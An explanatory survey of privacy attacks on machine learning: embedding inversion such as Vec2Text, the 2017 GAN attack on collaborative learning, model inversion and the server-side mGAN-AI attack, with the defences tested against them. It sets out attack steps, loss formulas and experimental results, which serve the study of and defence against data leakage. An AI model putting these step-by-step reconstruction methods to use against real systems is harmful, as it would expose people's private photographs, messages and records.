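# Reconstructing Inputs from Latent Codes and Embeddings: GAN Attacks, Text Inversion and Defences

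## Latent codes, embeddings and what it means to reconstruct an input

Inversion, in machine learning, is the recovery of an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, from the numbers that a model computed for it. Neural networks turn their inputs into long lists of numbers on the way to an answer, and companies and researchers often store or share these lists in place of the originals. Experiments have repeatedly shown that the lists can reveal the input, even though they look like noise to a human reader. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) used a method called Vec2Text, which exactly recovered 92% of passages of about 25 words in their most favourable test.

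### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder φ is a model, or the first part of one, that turns an input *x* into a vector *e* = φ(*x*), a list of numbers called a latent code. An embedding is a latent code of fixed length meant for use outside the model, for instance in a search engine. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* gives a typical case in which a sentence of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes 768 numbers. A sentence half as long would also become 768 numbers.

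*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes how text is usually converted into a vector. The encoder looks up a vector for each word, passes these vectors through a neural network that adjusts each one in light of its neighbours, and reduces the results to a single vector, often by averaging. One common training method takes pairs of related sentences, such as consecutive ones, and adjusts the encoder's parameters until the vectors of each pair are more alike than those of unrelated sentences. The closeness of one vector to another carries meaning, but no individual number in a vector has a meaning that a person could read off.

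The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder produced three numbers instead of 768, and gave "The train leaves at noon" the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), "The train departs at midday" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "She is allergic to penicillin" the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). The two train sentences would have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the first train sentence and the penicillin sentence would have a similarity of 0.36.

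### Where the vectors go

Search is a common reason for data owners to share embeddings with outsiders. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds the stored documents whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of a user's question and inserts those documents into a language model's prompt. A vector database stores the embeddings and runs the search, and many firms rent one from an outside provider. Morris and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the data owner sends the provider embeddings but no text. The server returns the index of the matching document, and the owner looks it up locally. A dishonest provider, or a thief, would still hold a vector for every document. Questions are exposed as well as documents, because the system must also convert each query into a vector, a step described in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026).

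Security specialists now take embedding inversion seriously. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) treats inversion of document embeddings as the main risk to mitigate. OWASP includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) in its list of ten leading risks for language-model applications, and the 2026 edition kept the category, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

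Latent codes are also shared during training. In split learning, a client such as a hospital runs the first layers of a model on its own data and sends the resulting latent codes to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The raw data stay with the client, but it sends codes repeatedly throughout training. Song and Raghunathan discuss a similar design, in which a user's device computes the embedding of a private message and sends it to a service provider. An organization may also share features, meaning latent codes, for thousands of images or records so that others can train models without seeing the originals.

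### What an attacker may recover

An attacker can breach privacy without recovering the original input, by learning only an attribute (a single fact about the input, such as who wrote a text). Song and Raghunathan trained classifiers to identify authors from embeddings, using only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With the most revealing type of encoder, the classifiers did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style.

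A class representative is a generated example that is typical of a class without being a copy of any one record. How much it reveals depends on the class. If the class is "horses", the attacker gets a picture of some horse. If the class is one person's face, the attacker gets a likeness of that person, who may care little that it isn't a copy of a particular record.

An approximate input corresponds to one particular record but contains errors. It might be a blurred version of a photograph, or most of the words of a message in the wrong order. An exact input reproduces the record in full.

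A more accurate reconstruction is not always more harmful. One that garbles a medical note but preserves the patient's name and diagnosis could do as much damage as a perfect copy. Morris and colleagues say that even where their reconstructed text matches the original poorly, an attacker may still infer the clinical area or the type of treatment.

It also matters whether the attacker is after training data or later inputs. Training data are the records from which a model learned its parameters. Later inputs are whatever the finished model processes, which for an encoder in a search product means every document and every query. Song and Raghunathan class embedding inversion and attribute inference as threats to later inputs, and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training set) as a threat to training data. A defence that protects training data may therefore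 leave later inputs exposed. Even if an encoder's parameters revealed almost nothing about any training record, it would still produce a faithful, and possibly invertible, embedding of a medical note written tomorrow.

### Attacking a shared model and inverting a single vector

Discussions of inversion often conflate two attacks that differ on nearly all of these points. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) attacked collaborative learning, in which several parties train one model by sharing parameters or updates but not their data. Federated learning is its best-known form. The attacker is a participant who never receives a latent code of anyone's record but sees the shared parameters change from round to round, and uses them to generate class representatives of another participant's training data. Hitaj and colleagues state that the generated image *X′* is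 not the private image *X*, however similar the two may look.

Embedding inversion tries to recover a specific input *x* from its vector, *e* = φ(*x*). The encoder has normally finished training, and *x* need not have been in its training set. Evidence about attacks on collaborative learning is therefore weak evidence about embedding inversion, and vice versa. For instance, a defence that obscures the updates in collaborative learning does not protect vectors already stored in a database.

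Inconsistent use of the term "model inversion" adds to the confusion. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it for attacks that reconstruct class representatives but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. In *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use it for the more ambitious goal of recovering data that closely resemble the private training set. Their survey includes the 2017 attack and attacks that recover what users typed into language models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, treats "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" as synonyms and covers attacks on intermediate representations under the same heading.

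### Generative adversarial networks

The attack on collaborative learning relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two parts. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into samples, such as images. The discriminator *D* takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, first improving *D* at telling real samples from generated ones, then adjusting *G* so that *D* gives its samples higher probabilities. The standard objective is:

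$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when *D* assigns high probabilities to real samples, and the second is high when *D* assigns low probabilities to generated ones. Updates to *D* increase the sum, while updates to *G* decrease it, which they can do only through the second term. With enough capacity in both networks, the generated samples at the optimum follow the same distribution as the real ones, so *D* can do no better than output one half for every sample.

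Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this min-max version as mostly of theoretical interest. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that training *G* to maximize log *D*(*G*(*z*)) works better in practice. Early in training, the generated samples are poor and *D* gives them a very low probability of being real. If that probability is 0.01, the slope of the original objective with respect to *D*'s raw score (the number that *D* converts into a probability) has a magnitude of only 0.01. The replacement's slope has a magnitude of 0.99, so the generator gets a training signal about a hundred times as strong.

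*G* learns entirely from *D*'s outputs and gradients, without access to the real samples. This matters for privacy because a classifier that several parties have trained on private data can serve as *D*, and Hitaj and colleagues exploited this.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can calculate how to change any candidate input so that its latent code moves towards a target. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. How much this limits the attacker depends on what the model returns. A classifier may return only a single label, but an encoder returns the whole embedding. A black-box attacker can therefore embed millions of public sentences to collect paired data (inputs with their embeddings). The attacker needs such data to train an inverter, a model that produces the input when given the latent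 code.

Definitions vary somewhat. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker also has the training data, and the category includes adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in use and design the attack around it. NIST calls intermediate cases "gray-box". Participants in collaborative learning have white-box access because the purpose of the arrangement is to share parameters. Morris and colleagues assume black-box access to the encoder, which they consider realistic because so many practitioners use the same few models. Someone who stole vectors without knowing which encoder produced them would start with less than black-box access.

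### Differential privacy

Many proposed defences add noise, and differential privacy is the standard way to state what the noise guarantees. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *A* and *A′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A')\in S]$$

With ε = 0.1, the presence of one record can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Smaller values give stronger privacy but require more noise, which reduces accuracy, so large values are common in practice. NIST cites the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61, making e^ε more than 300 million. The inequality is a worst-case bound and actual leakage may be far lower, but NIST cautions that the privacy obtained in practice is difficult to estimate.

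A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Record-level differential privacy hides the presence of a single item, such as one photograph, while user-level differential privacy hides everything that one user contributed. A record-level guarantee of ε weakens to *k*ε for a user with *k* records. For someone who contributed ten photographs, a reasonable ε of 1 per photograph becomes 10, and the factor e^ε grows from 2.7 to about 22,000. Hitaj and colleagues could therefore argue that record-level noise was the wrong protection against their attack, without claiming to have broken differential privacy, because a likeness of a person's face need not depend on any single photograph.

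With the embedding of a single document, there is no larger dataset to mask that document's contribution. The inequality must then compare two possible inputs, and the noise must make one document's vector plausible for any other document. This is much harder to do while keeping the vectors useful for search.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers usually score reconstructed text by its overlap with the original. Morris and colleagues give an example in which Vec2Text made a series of guesses at the sentence "Nabo Gass (25 August, 1954 in Ebingen, Germany) is a German painter and glass ..." The first guess was "Nabo Gass (11 August 1974 in Erlangen, Germany) is an artist." The second was much closer. Apart from a comma, it differed from the original only in having "b. 18" instead of "25" and "Egeland" instead of "Ebingen".

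Exact match is the percentage of reconstructions that are identical to the original. Token F1 ignores word order and is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined length of the guess and the original. The balanced form of ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the fraction of the guess's consecutive word sequences that also occur in the original. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and penalizes guesses that are too short.

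The second guess has 16 words and the original has 15, and they share 13, so token F1 is 26/31, or 84%. The four BLEU fractions are 13/16, 10/15, 7/14 and 5/13, which combine to 57%. The table gives the scores for both guesses, based on whole words and ignoring punctuation. Published scores are computed from tokens, so they differ slightly.

| Measure | First guess | Second guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
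| Token F1 | 54% | 84% |
| ROUGE-L | 54% | 84% |
| BLEU | 0% | 57% |
| Cosine similarity to the original's embedding | 0.85 | 0.99 |

ROUGE-L equals token F1 here because both guesses have their correct words in the right order. Reversing the word order of the second guess would leave its token F1 at 84% but lower its ROUGE-L to 6%. The first guess scores zero on BLEU because it shares no sequence of three words with the original, even though it has the right name, month and country. The second guess scores well on every metric except exact match, but it gets the day and town of birth wrong.

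## The 2017 GAN attack on collaborative learning

In the collaborative learning scheme that Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2015, participants take turns downloading parameters from a central server, training the model on local data, and uploading some or all of the resulting changes.

Hitaj and colleagues ran their attack on Shokri and Shmatikov's code. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who appears to follow the rules and has not broken into the server. They concluded from the attack's success that collaborative learning lets any participant spy on any other, whereas if everyone sends their data to one company, only that company can misuse it.

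### A round of the attack

Before training begins, the participants agree on the network's architecture and a list of class labels. The victim declares classes *a* and *b*, and the adversary declares *b* and *c*. The adversary has no examples of *a* and wants to know what they look like. It has no real data for *c* either, and will use that label for fakes. In the paper's illustration, *a* consists of handwritten 3s and *b* of handwritten 1s.

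Both parties first train honestly for several epochs (passes through their data), until the shared model and their local copies reach a chosen level of accuracy. Each later round goes as follows:

1. The victim downloads the shared parameters, trains on real 3s and 1s, and uploads the changes.
2. The adversary downloads the updated parameters and copies the model, to use the copy as the discriminator of a GAN.
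3. The adversary trains a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as 3s. The copy's own parameters stay fixed during this step.
4. The adversary generates a batch of these fake 3s and labels them *c*.
5. The adversary mixes the fakes with real 1s, trains the local model on the mixture, and uploads the changes.

The cycle repeats until training converges, by which time the adversary has a generator that produces typical members of class *a*. The adversary does all the extra work on its own device, and the victim sees only new parameters from the server. The adversary can also train on fakes alone, without the 1s.

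The victim unknowingly trains the discriminator on real samples, and the adversary trains it on generated ones. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police sketch artist, who has never seen the suspect and draws the face from an eyewitness's feedback.

### The generator's loss

The paper describes the training of the generator in words: the adversary runs it against the discriminator, targets class *a*, and updates it according to the discriminator's answer. This can be written as a formula. Let *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*k* | *x*) be the probability that the shared model, with parameters θ, assigns to class *k* for an image *x*. The generator's loss is then

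$$L_G=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid G(z))\big]$$

and the adversary adjusts only the parameters of *G* to reduce it. Two later accounts support this reading. Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2019), in *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, describe the objective as maximizing the probability of the target class. Sun, Chong and Ochiai (2021), in *Information Stealing in Federated Learning Systems Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, write it as the expected value of log *D*(*G*(*z*)). If the model gives a fake only a 2% probability of being a 3, the loss is 3.9. At 90%, it is 0.1.

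The formula needs no explicit test of whether an image is real, because the probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1. Suppose the model assigns a fake 30% to *a*, 5% to *b* and 65% to *c*. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores is then −0.70 for *a*, 0.05 for *b* and 0.65 for *c*. Training therefore changes the generator almost as strongly to lower the score for *c* as to raise the score for *a*. Since *c* contains only earlier fakes, lowering its score means removing the features the model uses to recognise them.

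### Why the false label draws out more detail

A model needs to learn very little to tell 3s from 1s. A 1 is usually a single upright stroke, so the model could distinguish them almost by width alone. Against such a model, a generator could get a high probability for *a* with any wide smudge, and the adversary would learn almost nothing about 3s.

That shortcut stops working once the adversary has trained the shared model to classify wide smudges as class *c*. The model now gives the victim's real 3s a substantial probability of being *c*, and the victim's next round of honest training corrects the error. To correct it, the model has to use features that real 3s have and smudges lack, such as two curves that open to the left. The adversary downloads the updated parameters, which now encode those features, and the generator uses them to produce better fakes. The model then needs even finer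 features to separate real 3s from the fakes. Hitaj and colleagues give the example of a victim whose phone holds pictures of Alice. The adversary labels the generated pictures of Alice as "Eve", so training on the victim's phone must pick out what distinguishes Alice's face from Eve's.

A short calculation shows how much larger the victim's updates can become. For each real 3, *x*, the victim's training reduces −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *x*). Let *h*(*x*) be the latent code that reaches the model's final layer, and let *w*<sub>k</sub> be that layer's weights for class *k*. The gradient for those weights is

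$$\nabla_{w_k}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid x)\big]=\big(p_\theta(k\mid x)-\mathbf{1}[k=a]\big)\,h(x)$$

where **1**[*k* = *a*] equals 1 for class *a* and 0 for the others. Suppose that before the attack the model gives a real 3 a probability of 98% for *a* and 1% for each of the other classes. The victim's training step then adds 0.02 × *h*(*x*), scaled by the learning rate, to the weights for *a*. After the fakes have entered class *c*, the probabilities might be 55% for *a*, 1% for *b* and 44% for *c*. The same step now adds 0.45 × *h*(*x*) to the weights for *a* and subtracts 0.44 × *h*(*x*) from the weights for *c*. The mark that this 3 leaves on the weights for *a* is more than 20 times as large as before. The adversary still doesn't receive the latent code of any single image, because each upload combines the effects of many 3s.

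The false label can also damage the shared model. If the fakes were perfect and as numerous as the real 3s, the model could do no better than split its probability evenly between *a* and *c* for every 3. How much damage occurs in practice is unclear. Sun and colleagues found that test accuracy held steady after the attack began, although precision and recall fell. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018), Wang, Song and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply and fluctuate from round to round.

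### Comparison with classical model inversion

An attacker who waits for training to finish can try an older method. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, showed how to recover a face from a facial recognition model, given only the person's name. Their algorithm starts from a blank image and changes its pixels step by step, by gradient descent, to reduce the cost

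$$c(x)=1-p_\theta(a\mid x)$$

The result is a single image that the finished model assigns to the target person with high confidence. No generator is involved.

Fredrikson and colleagues used the AT&T face dataset, which has 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people. To measure success, they showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a reconstruction beside five photographs and asked them to choose the matching person or answer that the person was not there. The best reconstructions came from the simplest of three models, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. For that model, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and they identified the target in up to 87% of the cases where the target was among the five photographs. Random guessing would have given just under 20%. Reconstructions from the two more complex models were fainter or blurrier. None of the three models was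 a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image and is widely used in image recognition.

To test this gap, Hitaj and colleagues trained a CNN on all 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and applied model inversion to the finished network. Model inversion failed to produce clear digits, although it worked well on a simpler, fully connected network. They then trained a generator alongside the CNN until the CNN's accuracy passed 97%, with a separate run for each of the ten digits, and the generator produced clear digits.

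They attribute the difference to how classifiers behave on unfamiliar images. A network can be accurate on real photographs and still give confident, meaningless answers on other images. In earlier work that they cite, researchers slightly altered pictures of a school bus, a temple and other subjects until a network classified them all as ostriches, though the pictures looked unchanged to a person. A search that adjusts pixels one image at a time can similarly produce an image that scores highly as a 3 but looks like noise. In the GAN attack, whenever the generator produces a meaningless pattern that the model classifies as a 3, the next round of training on fakes teaches the model to reject it.

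The GAN attacker in the experiment had both a generator and access to the model throughout training, whereas the model inversion attacker had neither. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fully trained CNN is safe. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack that uses a generator against a model after training has ended. The attacker trains the generator on public images, then searches for a realistic output that the target model assigns to the chosen class. Without a partial image of the victim to start from, the attack succeeded about 28% to 46% of the time, depending on the target network. Two of the three networks were the well-known CNNs VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Using a generator trained on public images apparently makes up for much of what an attacker loses by not having access during training.

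### Attacks during collaborative training

Hitaj and colleagues then tested the attack in collaborative learning, starting with two participants and MNIST. The victim held the digits 0 to 4, and the adversary held 5 to 9. The shared CNN had eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for the adversary's fakes. The generator turned 100 random numbers into a 32 × 32 pixel image. This was slightly harder for the adversary than the illustration with 3s and 1s, because the two parties had no class in common. The attack still produced recognizable versions of the victim's digits, even when participants shared only 10% of their parameters.

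For the AT&T faces, the victim held the photographs of 20 people and the adversary held those of the other 20, plus an extra label for fakes. Faces are harder to generate than digits, so the adversary trained the generator more often in each epoch. The generator reproduced the targeted faces well in some runs but with noise in others. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the noise to the small dataset, which kept the shared model's accuracy low when participants uploaded few parameters.

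The most striking run had 40 honest participants, each holding photographs of one person, and an adversary who had no photographs and trained only on the generator's output. The generator produced a good likeness of the person whose photographs were on the victim's device, even when the participants added noise for differential privacy. The adversary needed only the shared parameters and the victim's label. The setup also favoured the attack, because no person's photographs were split between participants.

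A further experiment isolated the effect of the extra, false label. Two participants with no classes in common trained a CNN on MNIST until its test accuracy exceeded 97%. In one version, the adversary only watched, training a generator against each new copy of the shared model. In the other, the adversary also trained on the generated images under the false label and uploaded the result. Hitaj and colleagues show images for two target digits, 0 and 3, and those from the active version are much clearer, even after only 50 epochs per participant. This is the best-controlled of their comparisons because the attacker and the model were the same with and without the false label. It supports their claim that deceiving the victim improves the attack over watching alone.

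They also noticed that the generator began to produce good images as soon as the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. They mention this in passing and give no measurements, so the figure is a rule of thumb for their MNIST setup. Still, it suggests that an adversary need not wait for training to finish, and that a model accurate enough to be useful can probably be attacked.

### How good were the images?

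Hitaj and colleagues judged their results by eye. They ran no line-ups like those of Fredrikson and colleagues and reported no similarity score. For MNIST, they printed each generated digit beneath the closest training image, measured by total absolute pixel difference. The pairs look alike, but this is weak evidence that the attack produced anything more than well-formed digits, because the victim had about 6,000 examples of each digit and any reasonable 3 will resemble at least one of 6,000 others.

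Sariyildiz and colleagues later reproduced the attack in order to test a defence. With two participants, they targeted five classes in each of two datasets, MNIST and the AT&T faces, and obtained images that closely resembled the targets. This independent confirmation is useful, although it again rests on visual inspection. In almost all of their experiments, the generator collapsed, meaning that it produced nearly the same image whatever random numbers it received. One good image may be enough for an adversary who wants to know what a particular person looks like, but for a varied class, a single repeated image reveals much less than the full range of examples that a GAN is supposed to produce.

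Sun and colleagues tried the attack in federated learning, where the server averages the participants' models. They used two participants for small greyscale pictures of objects and eleven for MNIST and for images of clothing. In the runs with eleven, ten honest users held one class each and the adversary held no real data. The generated images were noisier than with two participants but still clear enough to identify the class. When the target was the digit 1, the average Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) between the fakes and the victim's real images fell from 0.221 to 0.00173 over 49 rounds.

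The fall in distance is more informative than the final value. People write 1s with different slants and thicknesses, so even a perfect fake would be much further than 0.00173 from the average real one, unless the researchers rescaled or averaged the images first. Either way, a small distance to the class as a whole would not show that the generator had recovered a particular image.

Wang and colleagues had less success. When they ran the attack on the AT&T faces with 20 participants and averaged updates, the generator never converged on a face. They scored 400 images from each method with the inception score, which has a minimum of 1 and is higher when an image classifier recognizes the images confidently and the images differ from one another.

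| Source of the images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| GAN attack | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The GAN attack scored higher than model inversion, as in the original comparison, but its inception score was only about a third of the way from the minimum to the score of real photographs. The comparison calls for caution because Wang and colleagues were proposing a rival attack, which scored higher, and the inception score does not measure whether a face looks like the right person. They attribute the failure to averaging across 20 participants, which dilutes the adversary's false updates. This explanation is consistent with the evidence that much of the attack's effect comes from the false label, and with the noisier images that Sun and colleagues obtained from eleven participants.

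### When one class is one person

The experiments with faces appear to recover private photographs because each class held pictures of only one person. Hitaj and colleagues also trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and targeted a much broader class of about 6,000 pictures of horses. The GAN generated only generic horses. If the participants had given the class a meaningless name such as "jj3h221f", the images would still show an adversary that it contained animals and not cars or aeroplanes, but they wouldn't expose any picture in the victim's collection.

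Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) make the same point with photographs of people in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. They used the GAN attack on a gender classifier, with "female" as the target class. The GAN produced a generic female face that did not reveal whether a specific woman's photograph had been in the training data. They argue that such results show only that machine learning works as it should, since a classifier has to capture what the members of a class have in common. In their view, an attack violates privacy only if the adversary learns more about the training inputs than about other members of the same class. They see no evidence that the GAN attack meets this standard, or that the GAN can distinguish a training image from another image of the same class.

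This is a sound objection to describing the attack as the recovery of training data. Xie and colleagues also classify it as "partial recovery", because nobody can trace the generated images back to individual records. But the standard is too narrow as a general test of privacy. When a class consists of one person, its other members are just more pictures of that person. An attack could show the adversary a stranger's face and still count as harmless, as long as the image resembled all photographs of that person equally well.

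Hitaj and colleagues accept that the harm depends on the data. If a device holds ordinary medical records, the generator would produce records of patients who don't exist, and the adversary might learn nothing of interest. If all the records belong to cancer patients, the invented patients would all have cancer too, which could itself be a breach. Both examples are hypothetical, as the paper's attacks on collaborative learning used only images of digits and faces.

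Hitaj and colleagues did not run a simple control that could have shown whether the attack revealed anything about individual photographs. The victim would train on five of a person's ten pictures, and the researchers would check whether the generated face was closer to those five than to the five left out. Their face experiments are good evidence that a participant can obtain a likeness of someone whose photographs they have never seen, but leave open whether the likeness includes details specific to one photograph, such as an expression or a pair of glasses worn only once.

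## What the GAN attack needs to know, and the defences tested against it

In one experiment, Hitaj and colleagues gave the adversary no photographs, but it had the network's architecture, the list of labels and updated parameters in every round. The data also suited the attack, because each class contained similar pictures of one person, all held by one participant. The danger to a real project depends on how many of these advantages an attacker would have.

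### What every participant already has

The adversary needs the model's architecture and parameters, which collaborative learning gives to every participant. The adversary needs this access during training, because someone who obtains only the finished parameters can no longer influence the victim and must use an attack that works after training, such as model inversion. Access to predictions alone isn't enough to run the attack as designed, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator.

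Sariyildiz and colleagues designed a defence that removes part of this knowledge. They trace the vulnerability to the shared model's score for each class, which the generator can be trained to maximize. Their defence, key-protected classification, uses private keys to hide these scores.

The adversary also needs the list of labels to pick a target, and participants in the original scheme agree on this list before training. A label such as "Alice" shows whose likeness the generator is producing, but the attack requires only the class's position among the model's outputs. If the labels were meaningless, the adversary could target each output in turn and look at the results.

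The adversary's extra label for fakes has attracted more criticism. Wang and colleagues object that it changes the architecture of the shared model, which they think an ordinary participant could not do. The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) repeats the objection, and Zhu, Huang and Xie call the extra output impractical in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024). The criticism is fair when a company fixes the labels, as it would for a phone app. But if participants propose their own labels, the adversary can declare a class for which it has no data.

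The attack also works without the extra output. Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, adapted it to federated learning and ran it on a digit classifier with only the standard ten outputs. Their adversary labelled its fakes as one of the existing classes and still obtained recognizable images of the target digit.

### Which data are vulnerable

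The shared model must learn the target class well, which any useful project aims for anyway.

In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) note that the GAN attack also assumes that a single participant holds all the training data for the class and that the members of the class look alike. They consider these assumptions less practical in federated learning.

The attack can work even when no single participant is the sole owner of the target's examples. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, ten participants shared the digits evenly, except that the adversary had no examples of the target digit. The other nine all had examples of it, and the attack still produced recognizable images. However, an image based on nine people's handwriting reveals little about any one of them. Sole ownership is more likely with faces, because one person's phone may hold most of the photographs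 of its owner.

Similarity within the class matters more. Huang and colleagues tried the attack with only two participants on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on the AT&T faces. The images generated from CIFAR-10 gave little idea of the originals, while the faces were distorted but kept features such as glasses. They conclude that the attack threatens biometric data in general, including fingerprints and irises, although faces were the only biometric data they tested.

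### Whether the false updates survive averaging

In Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme, participants take turns, so the adversary's changes reach the next participant at full strength. In federated learning, the server averages the updates from each round. With *N* participants, the shared model *M* changes according to

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\frac{u_t^1+u_t^2+\cdots+u_t^N}{N}$$

where $u_t^k$ is the update from participant *k* in round *t*. The adversary's update therefore counts for only 1/*N* of the total. Wang and colleagues gave this as the reason why the attack failed in their test with 20 participants.

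Huang and colleagues measured the effect by varying the number of participants and the share the server selected at random for each round. The table shows how many rounds passed before the generated images became recognizable.

| Share selected | 10 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | Failed |
| 50% | 50 | 89 | 120 | Failed |
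| 30% | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

Diluting the adversary's update among many others in a round hinders the attack more than selecting the adversary infrequently. With 200 participants and 10% selected per round, the adversary would take part in only about 32 of the 320 rounds, but would supply one of the 20 updates each time. With all 200 selected, it takes part in every round but supplies only one of 200 updates, and the attack fails.

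An app with a very large number of users presents both obstacles. If a server selects 1,000 of a million phones per round, an adversary with one phone would take part about once in 1,000 rounds, and would then contribute a thousandth of the average. Lyu and colleagues judge the attack better suited to projects among a handful of businesses, which take part often and have powerful computers, than to consumer apps. They add that training a GAN is too demanding for typical consumer devices, though an attacker might join from a larger machine.

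Huang and colleagues succeeded with up to 100 participants, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' failure with 20. The data may partly explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues attacked faces, and Huang and colleagues tested faces with only two participants. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker can recover a face when the server averages many updates.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks, including the GAN attack, in federated learning with 10 or 100 participants. They concluded that none could effectively breach private data in realistic settings, even without a defence. However, most of their tests used a network built for CIFAR images, and Huang and colleagues' attack also did poorly on CIFAR-10. Their results are therefore a good reason to doubt that the GAN attack works on varied photographs, but a weaker reason to doubt that it works on faces.

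### Moving the attack to the server

Wang and colleagues' third criticism of the GAN attack was that it produces typical members of a class and can't single out one client's data. They addressed all three criticisms by assuming that the attacker runs the server. In ordinary federated learning, the server receives each client's update separately, so it has much more information than a participant who sees only averages. It also doesn't need an extra label or false updates.

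Their attack, mGAN-AI, starts each round by setting the discriminator's parameters to $M_t+u_t^v$, the shared model updated with only the data of the victim, *v*. The discriminator then learns three tasks: telling real images from generated ones, assigning images to classes, and telling the victim's images from those of other clients. The third task steers the generator towards the victim.

The server has none of the clients' images with which to teach these tasks. As examples of real images, it uses an auxiliary dataset, such as the test set that it keeps for checking the model's accuracy. For the third task, it constructs a set of synthetic images *X* for each client *k*, choosing images that would have caused nearly the same update as the client's real data:

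$$\min_X\;\big\|u_t^k-u_t(X)\big\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(X)$$

Here $u_t(X)$ is the update that training on *X* would produce. TV is the total variation, which penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noisy images. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the generator targeted one client by giving the victim's images a distinctive property. In a test with ten clients and MNIST, they rotated the victim's digits, and the generated digits were also rotated. In a test with faces, the victim held pictures of two people wearing glasses, while other clients held pictures of the same people without glasses. The generator produced both people with glasses.

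The result with glasses is better evidence of leakage from particular photographs than anything in the 2017 experiments, because a general likeness of either person could have left out the glasses. Wang and colleagues go further and describe mGAN-AI as reconstructing actual training samples. Their evidence is visual resemblance, but a new image with the same features as a training photograph would also resemble it.

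In an active version of the attack, the server isolates the victim by sending it a separate copy of the model that no other client trains. This improved the images, raising their inception score from 1.42 in the passive version to 1.61, although real photographs scored only 1.55. The passive version did not affect the shared model's accuracy, so clients would have no sign that anything was wrong.

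The GAN attack requires a dishonest server that can see individual updates unencrypted and has auxiliary data resembling the clients' data.

### Why record-level noise is the wrong protection

Hitaj and colleagues tested their attack against the noise that Shokri and Shmatikov had built into their scheme. In each epoch, a participant divides a privacy budget ε among the *c* parameter changes it may upload. With a budget of 100 or 10 per parameter, training took longer to converge, but the attack still worked on digits and faces. With 0.01, the generator failed, but so did the classifier, whose accuracy never rose.

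These budgets are much looser than they look. The layer sizes that Hitaj and colleagues report for their digit classifier imply about 106,000 parameters. Privacy losses can add up across parameters, so a budget of 10 per parameter allows a total ε of more than a million per epoch if a participant uploads every change. Even 0.01 per parameter adds up to more than 1,000. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the number of parameters prevents the scheme from giving a meaningful guarantee, and Hitaj and colleagues call its ε very large. The experiments show that this scheme's noise doesn't stop the attack, but they don't test record-level differential privacy at a budget most researchers would consider protective.

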